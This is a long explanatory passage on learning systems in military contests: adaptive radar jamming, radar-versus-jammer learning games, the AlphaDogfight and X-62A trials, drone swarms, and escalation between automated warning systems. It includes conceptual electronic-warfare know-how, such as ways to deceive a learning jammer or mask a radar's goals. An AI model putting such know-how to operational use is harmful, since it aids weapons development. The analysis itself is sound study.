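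In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed DARPA's radio contest and two jamming programmes, compares the method to a playbook. Engineers survey the enemy's equipment and program the responses in advance. This suited analogue radars, whose circuits largely determined which signals they could send. A software-defined radar can change its signals with new code. With ten settings for each of four features, it could send 10,000 different signals, and the jammer's library might contain only the few that the radar used in peacetime. The jammer has no stored countermeasure for an unfamiliar signal, and Defense One's *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* (2011) pointed out that engineers must record the enemy's signals before they can start developing one.

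### The adaptive loop

DARPA ran two programmes to develop jammers that work out a countermeasure during the encounter. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) began in 2010 and targeted radio communications, including the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010). Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 and targeted radars. DARPA's description of ARC implies a loop with these steps:

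1. Sense: pick out the unknown signal from other hostile, friendly and neutral ones.
2. Characterise: work out what the radar is doing and how much of a threat it poses.
3. Choose: design a countermeasure and transmit it.
4. Estimate the effect: watch how the radar's signals change.
5. Update: keep what seems to work, change what doesn't, and start again.

Human operators could give the countermeasure system commands and receive feedback, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). But an adaptive radar runs its own feedback loop, in which it senses the jamming, changes its signal and checks whether its echoes have improved. The two loops form a larger one whose gain neither designer controls.

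Both programmes were tested. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reported that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew BLADE's software in 2016 on a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, and collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) credited the programme with countering advanced threats "in minutes, not months". Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reported that BAE Systems, which developed ARC, said its system had adaptively countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment and would next face the most advanced American radars. Contractors have an interest in describing their tests favourably, and the phrase "advanced threats" does not specify whether the opposing radios and radars could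 learn.

### A game with four channels

A simple game shows what a radar or jammer can gain and lose by learning. For each pulse, the radar picks one of four channels, and the jammer picks one to jam without knowing the radar's choice. If both choose at random, the jammer jams one pulse in four on average.

Now suppose the radar always avoids the channel that the jammer has just used and picks at random from the other three. This seems prudent, and against a random jammer it costs nothing. But a jammer that has learned the habit will also ignore its previous channel, and it then hits one pulse in three. The radar can respond in turn, which sets off a longer chase:

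| Radar's rule | Jammer's rule | Pulses jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Choose at random | 25% |
| Avoid the channel just jammed | Choose at random | 25% |
| Avoid the channel just jammed | Never repeat a channel | 33% |
| Return to the channel just jammed | Never repeat a channel | 0% |
| Return to the channel just jammed | Always repeat the channel | 100% |
| Avoid the channel just jammed | Always repeat the channel | 0% |

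In the last row, the jammer does better by moving again, which brings the pair back to 33 per cent and restarts the cycle. Matching pennies produces the same kind of cycle.

The radar's original pattern would soon be detectable. A radar that chooses channels at random has only a 0.3 per cent chance of avoiding the jammed channel 20 times in a row. At 1,000 pulses a second, a jammer could have evidence of this pattern within a fiftieth of a second.

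Choosing channels at random is the radar's equilibrium policy, so no jammer can make it lose more than 25 per cent of its pulses. But a radar that does this also loses 25 per cent to a jammer that never leaves channel 1, while a radar that learns could lose none. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) therefore looks for policies that do better than the equilibrium policy in radio communications, although it notes that they can do worse against a jammer that adapts.

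Real channels are seldom equally useful, so the equilibrium is rarely an even split. *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (2022) approximately solved a game of several pulses in which the jammer had five options. The jammer used one option 51 per cent of the time in one situation and a different option 63 per cent of the time in another. Engineers can't work out such probabilities just by looking at a diagram of the channels, and a radar designed with a wrong estimate of the jammer's power would randomise in the wrong proportions.

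### A radar that learns alone

In many published experiments, only one side learns. *Enhanced Radar Anti-Jamming With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that most work on reinforcement learning for radars overlooks the jammer's ability to learn. *Evaluation of a Hybrid Neural–Polynomial Deep Q-Network for Switching-Aware Spectrum Selection* (2026) considers only random and regularly sweeping interference, neither of which reacts to the radar.

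*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a radar can learn under such favourable conditions. The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second. Each pulse has four parts, and the radar can send each part on any of three frequencies, which gives 81 possible pulses. One of the jammers checks the radar's last two pulses, then jams the most common frequency in them 70 per cent of the time and the second most common 30 per cent. This always leaves a third frequency free, so a radar that has learned the rule can transmit there.

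The most successful method counts how the jammer responded to each recent history, predicts the jammer's next move from those counts, and then adjusts the radar's policy. Liu and colleagues compared it with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. They measured how many pulses each method needed before the echo was consistently twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined.

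| Jammer's rule | Radar that models the jammer | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Same random mix throughout | 8 pulses | 40,000 pulses (40 seconds) |
| Fixed response to recent pulses | 1,200 pulses (1.2 seconds) | 200,000 pulses (over 3 minutes) |
| Random response to recent pulses | 2,200 pulses (2.2 seconds) | 1.2 million pulses (20 minutes) |

The difference matters in practice because an aircraft may be in range for only a few minutes. But the fast method assumes that the jammer's rule never changes. It gives every past observation equal weight, so if the jammer changed its rule after 2,200 pulses, the radar would need about 2,200 new observations to match the weight of the outdated ones. The radar also updates its policy by multiplicative weights, the learning rule that makes strategies spiral away from equilibrium when both players use it in matching pennies. The radar's policy might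 therefore never settle against a jammer that uses the same learning rule.

### When both sides learn

In *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a radar and a jammer against each other using a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The radar could send an ordinary pulse or a "cover pulse", a decoy on one frequency followed by the real pulse on another. The jammer could transmit noise or send back false copies of the radar's signal. The radar's reward was its probability of detecting the target, and the jammer's reward was the negative of that probability.

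The researchers trained the radar and the jammer in turn. A round counted as a win for the radar if its detection probability exceeded 0.6. When either side had won more than 55 per cent of 100 consecutive rounds, the researchers froze it, saved it as a "level" and trained the other until it caught up. They repeated this until they had seven levels of each.

In a second experiment, a new radar kept learning while the researchers replaced its opponent with a stronger jammer every 20,000 training episodes. Detection fell noticeably at each replacement and then partly recovered. The radar's detection probability peaked above 0.85 against the level-2 jammer but at only about 0.55 against level 7, where it missed the target roughly three times as often.

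The radar settled down against each frozen jammer, as expected when a learner faces a fixed opponent. The experiment can't show whether the contest as a whole converges, because it stopped at seven levels by design. An eighth jammer might have found a new tactic or returned to an old one. All the jammers in the reported tests also came from the same training process, so the radar may have the same trouble with unfamiliar opponents as the laser-tag agents did.

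Xie and colleagues then connected the trained policies to real signal generators and receivers. The level-7 radar kept its detection probability above 0.63 in every condition, but it faced only a level-5 jammer. Each decision took about 29 milliseconds, long enough for Liu's radar to send 29 pulses. A single computer controlled both sides, and when either side searched ahead, it used its opponent's actual current policy to predict the opponent's moves. No army would have that information, so real systems would probably plan less well and face unexpected moves more often.

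*Curiosity-Driven MARL Method for Dynamic Waveform Games Between Intelligent Radar and Jammer* (2025) describes the contest as having "unstable interactions". In its simulations, the radar trained against a sample of different jammers, which kept it from getting stuck on a mediocre tactic. This agrees with the wrestling experiments, where practice against older opponents also helped. However, the paper reports that the radar earned a higher reward, which doesn't mean that the pair reached equilibrium.

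The 2024 paper on enhanced anti-jamming used neural fictitious self-play. Each player trains one network to beat its opponent and another to imitate its own average past behaviour, then chooses its actions using a mix of the two. The method relies on the tendency of average play to approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. The paper reports rapid convergence, but a real enemy may use a different learning method.

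Much of the difficulty comes from the conflict of interest between radar and jammer. Radars in neighbouring cars also interfere with each other, but each driver benefits if the radars use different frequencies. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) shows that when car radars learn separately, without exchanging messages, their average play still converges to an approximate equilibrium.

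### What the jammer can't see

The jammer in Xie and colleagues' simulation received a reward based on the radar's detection probability. A real jammer can't observe that probability, so it must infer from the radar's transmissions whether the jamming is working, as DARPA expected ARC to do.

A radar's change of frequency can be weak evidence that jamming worked. Suppose a radar changes frequency after 80 per cent of successful jamming attempts and 40 per cent of failed ones, and that a quarter of attempts succeed. A change then raises the probability that the last attempt succeeded from 25 to only 40 per cent. If the radar changes frequency after every pulse anyway, a change is no evidence of success. A jammer that treats every change as a success may keep refining an ineffective technique throughout the encounter.

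The radar has an advantage here because it receives the jamming itself. Liu's radar identifies the jammer's frequencies from each returning signal, but only after the pulse, and the jammer may have changed frequencies by then.

### Teaching the enemy the wrong lesson

A learner that depends on its opponent's signals can be deceived. In a simple example from Xie and colleagues' experiment, the radar transmitted a decoy, called a cover pulse, for 20 microseconds and then the real pulse on a frequency 24 megahertz higher. The jammer copied the decoy and sent back three false echoes on the wrong frequency, which the radar filtered out.

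*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (2026) goes further, describing a radar that targets the jammer's policy. The radar first trains an imitation of the jammer from records of its behaviour. It then uses the imitation to find adjustments to its own pulses, within the limits of its equipment, that lead the real jammer to choose badly. The method is similar to that of the blocker that made a trained runner fall over without touching it. The paper reports that the adjustments improved detection in experiments.

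Deceiving a jammer over a longer period is worthwhile for a radar only if the jammer learns slowly, or if a few clear pulses at the right moment matter more than the total number. In the four-channel game, a radar could avoid the jammed channel for ten seconds so that the jammer learns the habit, and then start returning to that channel. During those ten seconds, the radar would lose about 830 more pulses than with random play. It would then need 3.3 seconds of completely clear transmission to make up the loss, and a jammer that learns quickly would detect the change long before that.

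In *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), Vikram Krishnamurthy of Cornell University examines how an enemy can tell whether a radar is optimising some goal and, if so, estimate the goal and predict the radar's next actions. The method resembles the way economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. The enemy varies the situation, for instance by flying differently, and records how the radar divides its limited power. If the radar chose plan A when it had enough power for plan B, and later chose B when it had enough power for A, no single goal explains both choices unless the radar was indifferent between them. If the choices are consistent, the enemy can narrow down which goals would produce them.

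The radar can hide its goal by choosing slightly worse responses that make the true goal look like a poor explanation of its behaviour. *Meta-Cognition* (2022) found that a small loss in performance can greatly distort the observer's estimate of that goal. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) and its successor, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), both leave open what happens when the observer knows about the masking.

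Radars can learn about jammers in the same way. In *Adaptive ECCM for Mitigating Smart Jammers* (2022), a radar refines its estimate of the jammer's goal after every exchange, and the estimate would eventually become exact. A jammer that masked its goal would undermine this result, and the radar might then produce a wrong estimate with high confidence.

### Modes kept for war

The simplest way to stop an enemy from learning a signal is not to transmit it, so armed forces keep some settings and procedures of their radars, radios and jammers in reserve. According to Rohde & Schwarz's paper, these "wartime reserve modes" are valuable if opposing commanders don't know or understand them before their first use, but an enemy who knew them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

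Each side keeps its reserve modes secret until war, so part of the enemy's behaviour lies outside every system's training distribution. If a radar and a jammer each have one peacetime mode and three reserve modes, they can meet in 16 combinations, and peacetime encounters reveal only one. Each side can test its own reserve modes against a guess at the enemy's, but nine of the combinations pair two reserve modes, and these first occur in war.

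Adaptive jammers are a partial answer to this problem. Tilghman says they can "expect the unexpected" and devise countermeasures to signals that nobody has programmed them to recognise. However, if a jammer adapts in peacetime, the enemy can see how it learns. An army may therefore switch off the learning until war begins, and it would then have little experience of how the jammer adapts to a real opponent.

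### Friendly and civilian signals

Tilghman argues that electronic warfare is a good place to use autonomy because the software doesn't control a lethal system and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. This is reasonable if a bad decision only wastes a jamming signal, but less convincing if the jammer blocks an ambulance dispatcher's radio for a minute or the enemy mistakes a radar's new mode for preparation to fire.

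ARC's first task was to separate hostile signals from friendly and neutral ones, and in flight tests BLADE picked up mobile phones as well as military radios. A phone that triggers a bomb may use the same network as thousands of others. Even a jammer that identifies its target correctly may be rewarded only for its effect on the enemy. Two countermeasures that blind the radar equally well would then score the same, even if one also disrupts every other user nearby.

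Protecting civilian channels can have side effects. Suppose air traffic control uses channel 4 in the four-channel game. If the rules bar the jammer from that channel but not the radar, the radar will learn to stay there because it never gets jammed. The radar then interferes with air traffic control, which neither side's engineers intended. If the radar must also avoid channel 4, only three channels remain, and the jammer hits one pulse in three instead of one in four. Protecting civilians therefore reduces the radar's performance, and its owner will be more tempted to relax the rule as the jamming gets worse.

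An army can also disrupt its own equipment. In 2020 DARPA announced a programme to protect receivers that cover a wide range of frequencies, and noted that separating the antennas is often not enough to prevent self-interference. Such interference could also spoil a learning jammer's training data, since a receiver swamped by its own side's transmitter can't observe how the enemy has responded.

Several learning radars on the same side may also interfere with each other. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) compares joint and separate learning by such radars in a band they share with users who don't adapt. Learning together might improve coordination, but it could also give every radar the same exploitable behavior.

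To explain an episode of interference, investigators need to know what the system had learned by then. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, recommended that the Pentagon work on traceability for systems that keep learning from live data. In their assessment, most American military research programmes on autonomy and AI did not mention safety or security attributes.

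### Evidence from combat

The public accounts of ARC and BLADE describe only plans and tests. Tilghman told AFCEA that he could not discuss schedules or testing techniques because the subject was sensitive, and he predicted the technology would be available in five to ten years. In November 2016 DARPA gave BAE Systems another $13.3 million for ARC, according to I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA* (2016). DARPA's *BLADE* page lists that programme as complete, which does not show whether any of the armed services adopted the result.

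This silence is weak evidence either way. An army would have good reason to hide a successful learning jammer, because the enemy could start training against it, and just as much reason to hide one that had failed or disrupted the army's own radios. The published simulations are therefore the best available guide to how radars and jammers behave when they learn from each other, but they rely on guesses about the capabilities of military equipment.

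Even observers close to the fighting would find it hard to recognise a learning system, because a jammer with a frozen policy and 500 stored countermeasures can switch between them so quickly that it seems to adapt. Captured jammers would be better evidence. If two left the factory with identical software, received no updates, and held different stored policies after a month at the front, at least one had probably been learning.

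## What have air-combat and swarm trials shown?

Armed forces have been more open about dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft, than about jamming. In August 2020 DARPA streamed dogfights between AI pilots live on YouTube, and it has since tested similar software on a real jet. Trials between opposing drone swarms are much rarer.

### AlphaDogfight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight teams competed against each other, each flying a simulated F-16. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the event from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and a series of practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level whatever the other aircraft did, and the most advanced had learned by self-play.

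The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day of the final and each other on the second. The best four went on to a knockout round on the third day, and the winner then faced a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

| Match on the third day | Kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems v Aurora | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v Banger | 5–0 |

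According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent killed other AI pilots 213 times in all and died 16 times. If that count includes the knockout matches, six of the deaths came in its last 40 fights, against the strongest opponents.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules from the viewpoint of Lockheed Martin's team. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage for as long as it kept its opponent inside a cone in front of its nose, 2 degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet,

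damage per second = (3,000 − *d*)/2,500.

The rate was 0.8 at a distance of 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet, which rewarded pilots for getting close. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### Playing chicken

Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent at the start of a fight, attacked as the two closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots rarely practise this. A US Navy squadron commander explains in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide. He estimates that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds to aim and shoot.

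Software that acts 50 times a second can make 150 corrections in three seconds. But if an aircraft crosses the 2,500 feet of gun range in that time, it reaches the other aircraft 0.6 seconds later, so a pilot who keeps shooting until the last moment has almost no time to get out of the way.

The tactic also relied on perfect information, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and health. At 1,000 feet the cone extends about 17 feet to either side of its centre line, so an error of 20 feet in the opponent's position could make a perfectly aimed attack miss.

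The simulation understated the danger of collisions. Pope and colleagues write that an aircraft could lose health to the opponent's gun or by breaking the altitude limit, but they mention no penalty for hitting the other aircraft. The winner also didn't have to fly through the loser's wreckage, which can destroy a real aircraft's engine.

Adding collisions to the simulator might not have solved this. If a collision destroys both aircraft and the score is zero-sum, each side gets 0, as in a draw, so a pilot who is about to lose would do better by ramming the opponent. To discourage this, the developer has to score a collision as a defeat for both sides, which means the game is no longer zero-sum.

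The agents' own rewards also encouraged head-on attacks. Lockheed's entry switched between three separately trained policies. One was rewarded for getting behind its opponent, as human pilots try to do. The other two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack head-on.

In a head-on pass, safety depends on what both pilots do. Suppose one team trains its agents by self-play and they always break to their own right, while another team's always break to their own left. Two aircraft from the same team turn away from each other and pass safely. Two from different teams turn to the same side and may collide, although each passed thousands of similar tests. AlphaDogfight's scoring gave the teams little reason to look for this problem.

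### What the human match proved

Banger had watched Heron's earlier matches and tried to evade its opening attack. He survived the first passes in the last fight, but the agent still won. The squadron commander said that the agent made 15 valid gun attacks over the five fights and Banger made none.

The 5–0 result is reasonable evidence that the agent was better at this game, because a pilot with a 40 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all five only about 8 per cent of the time. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's second-placed agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one unusually good program.

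But the simulation gave the software an advantage. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and followed the habits of a pilot who expects to survive. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the Air Force instructor who co-hosted the broadcast called the agent's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 training. DARPA's acting deputy director nevertheless said that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. The trials support only the much narrower claim that software can learn to win a simulated gunfight with perfect information.

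### A difference of one millionth

Pope and colleagues found that the same simulated fight could have different winners on different computers. They ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated until the F-16 left its original path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss.

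An error of one millionth grows to 1 after about 20 doublings, which takes 300 seconds, the length of the fight, if it doubles every 15 seconds. Part of the growth probably came from the opponent, which reacted to each small change in the aircraft's path, causing further changes.

The team trained new policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. The two types of processor then produced matching results, but the fight was still sensitive to small differences. In real flight, a gust or a slightly worn engine would change an aircraft's path by far more than a millionth.

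The finding also limits what an army can learn from captured software. Even with both sides' programs, an army can reliably predict a duel only if its simulation performs every calculation as the original hardware would. If it runs the captured program on its own processors, it could predict victory in a duel that it would lose. It should therefore simulate many slightly different versions of each duel and measure how often it wins.

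### Moving to a real jet

AlphaDogfight led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put such software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), software from four developers flew the aircraft in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot could take control. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but noted "some differences" from the simulations.

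In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first in-air tests of their kind. Developers first had to teach the software rules that the simulated contest had left out. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) lists both combat training rules and limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the developers added the structural limits before the live flights.

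The tests lasted two weeks. The X-62A began with defensive flying, then moved to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the distance of the closest passes by Heron's simulated agent. Two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit switched between AI agents during the flights.

Shield AI, one of the developers and by then the owner of Heron Systems, says in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the software too aggressive when it closed in for a gun attack.

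They recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reported that precision and safety improved immediately. In AlphaDogfight, nobody had to fly alongside the agent, so approaching very fast had no drawback for it.

The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Engineers sometimes loaded a new version after take-off. If rival air forces could do the same in war, a pilot or machine might face two versions of an opponent's software on one mission.

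### How safe were the flights?

During the dogfights, the pilots on board never had to use the switch that turns off the AI, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the software broke no training rules. These are good results, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if pilots had to take over on 13 per cent of flights on average, 21 flights in a row without a takeover would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening. The constant changes to the software also make the record harder to interpret.

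DARPA and the Air Force have kept the score of the dogfights secret, so the public can't tell how much the added rules reduced combat performance.

The human opponent followed an agreed plan and safety rules too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, noted that the X-62A programme had not included real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the software used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards an airborne target. Lockheed Martin counted 27 completed intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. That count leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't give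 a success rate.

Another approach is to put a separate safety filter between the pilot and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a September 2024 test of one on the X-62A. When the aircraft nears a limit, the filter blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. Human pilots tried to break the limits, and the filter passed all 14 tests. Like a price cap, such a limit requires no knowledge of the opponent. But an opponent that learns where the filter takes over could exploit it, for instance by flying close to make the aircraft turn away.

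None of these flights put AI pilots in control of both aircraft. DARPA plans to test several AI agents in live flight on a group of modified F-16s, which flew autonomy tests in June 2026. The agency says it wants human pilots to command teams of such aircraft, so these tests may not set two independently built agents against each other either.

### Swarm against swarm

Small drones are cheap enough for live trials with many aircraft on each side. The Naval Postgraduate School in California did much of the early work. In August 2015 its researchers flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once, all on the same side, under a single operator. In February 2017 the school and the Georgia Tech Research Institute flew two swarms of up to ten aircraft against each other, probably the first live encounter between swarms.

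Two months later DARPA held the Service Academies Swarm Challenge at Camp Roberts, a National Guard post in California. DARPA says more than 40 students from the US military, naval and air force academies took part. Each team developed its own tactics for attack and defence, and could fly up to 25 drones at a time, according to Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017).

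The game was a version of capture the flag, played with a mix of fixed-wing aircraft and quadcopters. Teams earned points for "tagging" enemy drones with a simulated weapon, landing on the enemy's goal, and launching their own drones and keeping them airborne. The Naval Academy won. Programme manager Timothy Chung said the teams had "absolutely achieved their goal" of 25-on-25 battles, according to I-Connect007's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities*.

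The goal was to make such battles happen at all, which was difficult. If each of 25 drones has a 95 per cent chance of launching successfully, all of them launch only 28 per cent of the time. A team can also win through better launching and maintenance, so the final ranking is weak evidence of how the two sides' tactics affected each other.

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots that could help infantry in cities. In its last field experiment, one person directed 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles, according to Raytheon, which developed the system. The swarms mostly searched buildings and surrounded objectives. The experiment tested whether one person could manage so many machines, but it was not mainly a contest between two autonomous sides.

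Very few public trials have pitted independently built swarms against each other. The two contests of 2017 only partly qualify, because the teams wrote separate tactics but flew the same types of aircraft under common rules. Unlike an army at war, each team therefore knew how fast the opposing aircraft could fly and how their simulated weapons worked.

### When the smaller swarm wins

With so few live trials, planners depend on calculations and simulations. The best-known calculation comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who studied air warfare during the First World War. Suppose side A has *A* units, side B has *B*, and every surviving unit destroys enemies at the same rate *k*. Then

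d*A*/d*t* = −*kB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*,

so *A*² − *B*² stays constant throughout the battle. If ten drones fight eight equal ones, the difference is 100 − 64 = 36. When the eight are all gone, √36 = 6 of the ten are left. This is Lanchester's square law, and it explains why a small advantage in numbers can be decisive.

The law describes an average outcome. In a version with chance, where each surviving drone is equally likely to make the next kill, a side with eight drones beats a side with ten about 21 per cent of the time. A planner who runs only one trial could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

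A small change in tactics can reverse the prediction. If the ten drones arrive as two groups of five, the eight destroy the first group and have about 6.2 left on average, then destroy the second and finish with 3.7. A delayed radio message could split a swarm this way by accident.

Sensing matters in a similar way. If fog or jamming lets each of the ten drones fire only a fraction *s* of the time, their strength in the formula falls from 100 to 100*s*. If the eight can still fire all the time, the ten lose when *s* is below 0.64.

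Communication also helps a swarm avoid attacking the same target twice. Suppose ten drones fight eight, every drone has one shot that never misses, and both sides fire at the same moment. If all the drones choose targets at random, the larger side keeps 4.3 drones on average and the smaller side keeps 2.1. If only the smaller side can divide up its targets, it destroys eight drones and leaves the larger side with 2. The smaller side still keeps 2.1 on average, so better communication has cancelled out the difference in numbers.

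Which trained policy performs best can depend on the opponent. Pope and colleagues tested two of their simpler policies, a cautious shooter and an aggressive one, in 100 fights each against successive versions of their main agent. Against one version, the cautious shooter won 29 fights and the aggressive one won 21. Against a later version, the cautious shooter won 18 and the aggressive one won 26. Chance could explain a good part of this reversal.

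### Drone against drone in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more encounters between opposing drones than any trial. By 2025 Ukrainian units were regularly using small, fast interceptor drones against Russian reconnaissance drones and Shaheds. Typically, a ground radar finds the target, and a pilot steers the interceptor towards it by video, then rams it or detonates a charge beside it. Some interceptors have software that can take over once the camera has found the target, but the pilot usually does most of the flying before that.

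Russia responded by flying some drones higher and developing faster, jet-powered Shaheds. Ukrainian specialists also reported Russian reconnaissance drones with rear-facing cameras and software that starts an evasive turn when an interceptor approaches. Ukrainian developers in turn worked on faster interceptors and better homing software. This exchange resembles the chase between software releases in matching pennies, except that each side can also invent new moves. People made most of these changes, over weeks or months.

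If a self-steering interceptor meets a drone that evades automatically, they form a loop in which each reacts to the other, as in the duel over the housing estate. How often this has happened isn't publicly known. The loop would be brief, because an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour behind a Shahed at 185 closes the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds. If the drone turns and the interceptor corrects every two seconds, there is time for about eight exchanges before the interceptor hits or overshoots. Eight turns are still enough to move both drones away from where either operator expected the fight to end.

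Lanchester's square law doesn't fit these fights well because an interceptor that destroys itself along with its target can't attack another. If every attack succeeds, ten interceptors against eight attack drones leave two, whereas the square law predicts six.

Developers' success rates need similar care, because they depend on which launches the developer counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 interceptors, of which 60 find their target and 42 destroy it. The maker can truthfully advertise a 70 per cent success rate by counting only the interceptors that found their target, although only 42 per cent of all launches succeeded. Neither figure shows how many misses were caused by automatic evasion. Investigators would need recordings from both drones to find out, and each army would have to recover the other's recordings.

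## Can two automated warning systems mistake each other for attackers?

Ukrainian interceptors and Russian drones really are enemies, but when two patrols face each other across a border in peacetime, there is usually no attack to detect, so nearly every alarm is false. An automated warning system consists of sensors and a classifier, which is software that sorts sensor readings into categories such as "airliner" or "incoming missile". If one side's classifier makes a mistake and its weapons react, the other side's sensors will detect the reaction.

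### How an error feeds itself

Suppose air-defence battery A and armed drone B are on opposite sides of a border.

1. B makes a steep turn on its normal patrol, and A's classifier wrongly labels this as the start of an attack.
2. A takes a defensive step and locks its targeting radar onto B.
3. B's receiver correctly detects the lock. B's software treats a lock as preparation to fire, so B arms a missile and turns towards the battery.
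4. A's radar correctly detects the turn, and A's software raises its estimate that B is attacking.

Only the first step contains a false reading. The later measurements are accurate, but each adds real evidence for a false conclusion. By the fourth step, that conclusion is no longer entirely false, because B has armed a missile and may use it. The two patrol boats described at the start would fire on each other even without an error, whereas A and B would not have escalated if A's classifier had classified the first turn correctly.

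The political scientist Paul Bracken described a similar loop between whole armed forces in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). The United States and the Soviet Union had each connected their satellites, radars and intelligence centres closely to their nuclear forces, so that a warning could quickly raise the level of alert. Each side's sensors also watched the other's forces, so if one side dispersed its bombers as a precaution, the other would notice and might take precautions of its own, which the first would notice in turn. Bracken argued that in a crisis the two warning systems could behave as one tightly coupled system, and he compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914. As far as is publicly known, the two sides never put all their nuclear forces on high alert at the same time, so his argument was never fully tested during the Cold War.

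### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks (a track is the path of one object that the radar follows). If one track in 100,000 is a real attack, then 100,000 tracks produce an average of 0.99 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

0.99/(0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

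The classifier mistakes only one harmless track in a thousand for an attack, but there are so many harmless tracks that false alarms vastly outnumber real ones. Detecting every attack would hardly change the chance that an alarm is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise that chance to about 9 per cent.

A second alarm is strong evidence of an attack if it is independent of the first. A separate sensor with the same accuracy would confirm 99 per cent of the real attacks but only 0.1 per cent of the false alarms, so if both raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 91 per cent.

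A's own radar lock caused B to turn towards the battery, so the turn is not independent evidence of an attack. Suppose that after a lock, 95 per cent of attacking drones turn towards the battery, as do 90 per cent of harmless ones, because their developers programmed them to face a threat. The turn then barely changes the chance of a real attack, which stays at about 1 per cent. Software that counted the turn as an independent alarm would put the chance at 91 per cent.

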